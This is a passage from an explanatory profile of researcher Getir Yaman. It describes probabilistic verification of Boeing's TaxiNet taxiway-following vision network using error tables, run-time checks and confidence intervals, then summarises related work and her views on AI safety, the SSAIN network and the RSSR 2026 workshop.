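Boeing's experimental system keeps an aircraft close to the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading, the angle at which it points away from the line. On average, the estimates were wrong by about 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees. A controller steers using these estimates, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes another image.

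Boeing's two safety conditions were that the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, which keeps it on the taxiway, and must never point more than 35 degrees away from the line, because the aircraft would then be hard to manoeuvre.

To model the camera and network directly, the team would have had to describe every image that light and weather could produce. They treated the two as a single component with known error rates instead. They divided the distance into five bands and the heading into three, then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known answers. It produced these results for heading:

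| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 67.5% |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 95.7% |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 51.6% |

TaxiNet classified 4,748 of the 7,035 images in the first row correctly, so in the model the chance of recognising a straight heading is 4,748 / 7,035, or 0.675. Some mistakes are small. The boundary between "straight" and "right" is at about 11.7 degrees, so an error of one degree can put an aircraft in the wrong band. Others are serious, such as the 211 images in which the aircraft was heading right and TaxiNet classified it as heading left.

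The table becomes part of a Markov chain. At each step, the table gives the probability of each estimate, the controller chooses a command based on the estimate, and the command moves the aircraft to its next true position. Suppose the aircraft is on the line and heading straight. With probability 0.304, TaxiNet estimates that it is heading left. The controller will then usually turn right, which takes the aircraft off a correct course. The controller could correct this after the next image, but TaxiNet recognises a right heading only about half the time.

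The size of this model depends on the number of bands, not the size of the network, so the method could also handle a much larger network. The team treated errors in distance and heading as independent, which is a simplification because glare could spoil both estimates at once.

### The run-time check

The team also looked for patterns of activity inside TaxiNet that tend to accompany large errors. An image that produces one of these patterns fails the check, and the system takes another image. After a set number of failures in a row, the system stops and hands control to a fallback, such as the pilot. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed, and the team built a second set of error tables from those images alone.

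Păsăreanu and colleagues show the failure probabilities only as graphs, but the extended version of the paper, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), includes the code for the models. A hand calculation from that code, for an aircraft that starts on the line and makes three moves, gives these approximate values:

| Failure | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
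| Leaves the taxiway | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Turns too far | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The check cuts both risks by about half. Even the reduced risks would be far too high for a real aircraft, but TaxiNet was at an early stage and the model of the aircraft's movement was simple. According to Păsăreanu and colleagues, Boeing was more interested in the trends than in the exact numbers and was retraining the network in response to the error tables.

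The model gives every new image the same 82.1% chance of passing the check. Three failures in a row would therefore happen only about 0.6% of the time. But in fog, one failure is likely to be followed by another, so the system could hand over control more often than the model predicts.

The error rates are also only estimates from a limited number of images. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) criticises an earlier model of this general kind because such estimates may be too optimistic, which could lead engineers to approve an unsafe system. Păsăreanu and colleagues partly addressed this problem with FACT, a program that uses the image counts to calculate a confidence interval for each failure probability. At confidence levels from 95% to 99%, the intervals stayed below about 4% for leaving the taxiway and 6% for turning too far, and they were narrower with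 the check.

The intervals leave out any mistake that never appeared in the data. TaxiNet never classified a left heading as a right one in 2,101 images, but a true error rate of up to about 0.14% is still consistent with that result at the 95% level.

### When conditions change

The analysis assumes that the images are representative of what the aircraft will encounter and that conditions do not change over time. Confidence intervals account for having too few images, but not for images taken in the wrong conditions. Păsăreanu and colleagues described their method as an average-case analysis and left both assumptions for future research.

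Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. A single table built from equal numbers of each would put its accuracy at about 73%, which is too low for bright conditions and too high for dark ones.

Three of the five authors had worked on the 2023 study, but Getir Yaman had not. The five built a separate error table for each condition. The risk over a bright stretch followed by a dark one is then the chance of failing in the first, plus the chance of getting through the first and failing in the second. They also found a way to put an upper limit on the risk when nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance. An expert still has to identify the conditions and supply images of each, so the analysis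 would not cover snow if the expert left it out.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, tried to measure whether a safety result still applies in a new environment. They gave each error rate a range and calculated the highest risk within those ranges. They then used data from the new environment to estimate how likely its error rates were to fall within the ranges. An engineer might learn, for example, that the new environment has a 95% chance of fitting the model, and that if it does, the system is safe at least 99% of the time. They tested the method only on an artificial navigation task and a simulated car climbing a hill.

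Another option is to watch for changes while the system runs. In *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance*, Fan et al. (2025) found that a change in a robot's data reduced its probability of safe operation by about 15%, which invalidated their original analysis. They plan to monitor the robot's performance, treat accuracy below 90% as a sign that conditions have changed, and update the network.

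Four of the TaxiNet authors, again without Getir Yaman, developed a method that needs no representative images. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) assumed that TaxiNet could make any error and worked out which sequences of estimates would still keep the aircraft safe. A monitor can stop the system as soon as the estimates depart from those sequences. This works in any light, provided that the models of the controller and the aircraft are accurate. The drawback is that the monitor is almost certain to stop the system on a long enough journey, although a more accurate network delays this.

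### Predicting violations before they happen

Some changes are gradual enough for a system to act in time. *Predicting Nonfunctional Requirement Violations in Autonomous Systems*, by Fang, Getir Yaman and three colleagues, presented a method in February 2024 that lets an autonomous system predict when it will break a nonfunctional requirement, so that it can take preventive action. Nonfunctional requirements concern how well a system works, such as its speed or reliability. Getir Yaman was the paper's second author. Fang and colleagues argue that prevention is better than recovering from a failure, but only if the predictions are accurate, arrive in time and do not take too much computing power.

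The other four authors had already worked on the problem without her. *PRESTO* (Fang, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) used parametric model checking, which produces a formula instead of a single number. For the robot arm described earlier, which jams on 2% of attempts and drops the part on 8%, the chance that it ever jams is the jam rate divided by one minus the drop rate, or about 2.2%. If the limit is 2.5%, the arm will reach it when the drop rate rises to 20%. If the drop rate rises by two percentage points a week, the operators have six weeks to repair the arm.

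Getir Yaman's doctoral method reduced the computation needed to recalculate a result after a change, whereas this approach estimates the effect of changes before they happen. It relies on a trend, so it would not predict the sudden failure of a part.

### Her views on AI safety

In her November 2025 interview with the University of York, Getir Yaman said that as AI became more powerful and widespread, she realised that traditional safety methods "were no longer enough" because AI learns from data, keeps adjusting to new circumstances, and interacts with people and its surroundings in complex ways. The TaxiNet study supports part of this view. Model checking could not handle the network directly, but it was still useful once the team had measured the network's errors.

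She named four main challenges, drawing on her research and on feedback from industry. One is that AI systems can change unpredictably as they learn or update their behaviour. Under this challenge she included the difficulty of turning human values into requirements and of judging whether a system is fair. Her research on SLEEC rules is directly relevant to turning values into requirements, since even experts wrote rules that conflicted. Her results are less relevant to systems that keep learning, because her doctoral research dealt with changes that engineers could describe and the TaxiNet analysis treated the network as fixed.

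Another challenge is that large models, such as language models, can behave in surprising ways and are vulnerable to attack. This is a general judgement about the field, but her own papers on language models use them to help people write and repair rules, and her main verification studies are about robots, drones and a vision network.

She also argued that safety, security and social concerns are connected, so fixing one problem can make another worse. Her example was that making a system more transparent can weaken its security. For instance, if Boeing published the rules behind TaxiNet's run-time check, regulators could examine them, but an attacker could use them to design misleading images that pass the check. She did not cite a study of this trade-off, but her results include a different one. In the dressing robot's design, removing a conflict meant accepting a slower call for help.

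Her fourth challenge is that AI is becoming more complex and more widely used, so assurance methods have to work on a larger scale. In her own work, the team could calculate TaxiNet's confidence intervals for only a very short period before reaching a two-hour limit, and her checks on SLEEC rules slowed sharply when the rules had long time limits.

She does not appear to have taken a public position on extreme risks from AI, pausing its development, or how governments should regulate it.

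In *Human empowerment in self-adaptive socio-technical systems*, Boltz, Getir Yaman and colleagues (2024) discuss people's control over automated decisions in systems that combine people with software that adjusts its own behaviour. They begin with fears about the "unbridled adoption" of software that makes decisions by itself, and argue that such systems need ways to balance the needs and values of individuals, communities and society. Getir Yaman was second of the six authors.

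Boltz and colleagues propose adding elements called Connectors and Mediators to support the interactions between these groups, with audits by an outside party. Their example is a robot that helps decide which patients in a hospital emergency department need treatment first, where a patient's wish for quick treatment could conflict with fairness to others who are waiting. The paper sets out a vision for future research, so it shows what its six authors think such systems need more than whether their design would work.

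### SSAIN and the RSSR workshop

UK Research and Innovation, the national public research funder, pays for the Safety and Security of AI Network (SSAIN), and John McDermid supervises it. Getir Yaman told the University of York that in the project she aimed to develop methods for assessing the safety and security of AI systems, study how different risks affect one another, and identify new kinds of failure in language models and AI agents. She planned to test the methods in realistic settings with colleagues who work on robotics, transport and autonomous vessels.

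McDermid (2025) had written about the same gap earlier that year in *AI Safety and Security*, noting that engineers have long known that a security weakness can cause a safety problem, but that the two disciplines still do not work together well. SSAIN does not appear to have published any results of its own yet, so it is too early to judge whether it has brought the two fields closer.

Getir Yaman and her fellow organisers scheduled RSSR 2026, *The International Workshop on Resilience for Safe, Secure and Responsible Systems*, for the week of 12 October 2026 in Munich, alongside a conference on automated software engineering. In their call for papers, they argued that a system can run accurately and without crashing yet still break regulations or ethical standards. They asked for ways to detect such violations while a system is running, help it recover, and protect it from attacks on its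 safety or ethical limits. They also wanted ways to measure resilience, so that engineers could compare different systems, or the same system under different attacks and disruptions.
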